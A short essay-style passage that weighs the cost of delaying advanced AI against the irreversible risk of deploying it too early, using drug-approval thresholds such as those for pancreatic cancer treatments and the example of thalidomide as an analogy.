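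The deaths that Bostrom counts during a delay of advanced AI are like the ones in India, but the danger of deploying it too soon is unlike thalidomide, because nobody could correct a mistake that ended civilisation. The rule for approving drugs gives some idea of the difference. Wrongly approving a drug for pancreatic cancer does a tenth as much harm as wrongly rejecting one, so a 9% chance that the drug works is enough to approve it. If a wrong approval did a hundred times as much harm as a wrong rejection, the regulator would need to be 99% sure that the drug works.
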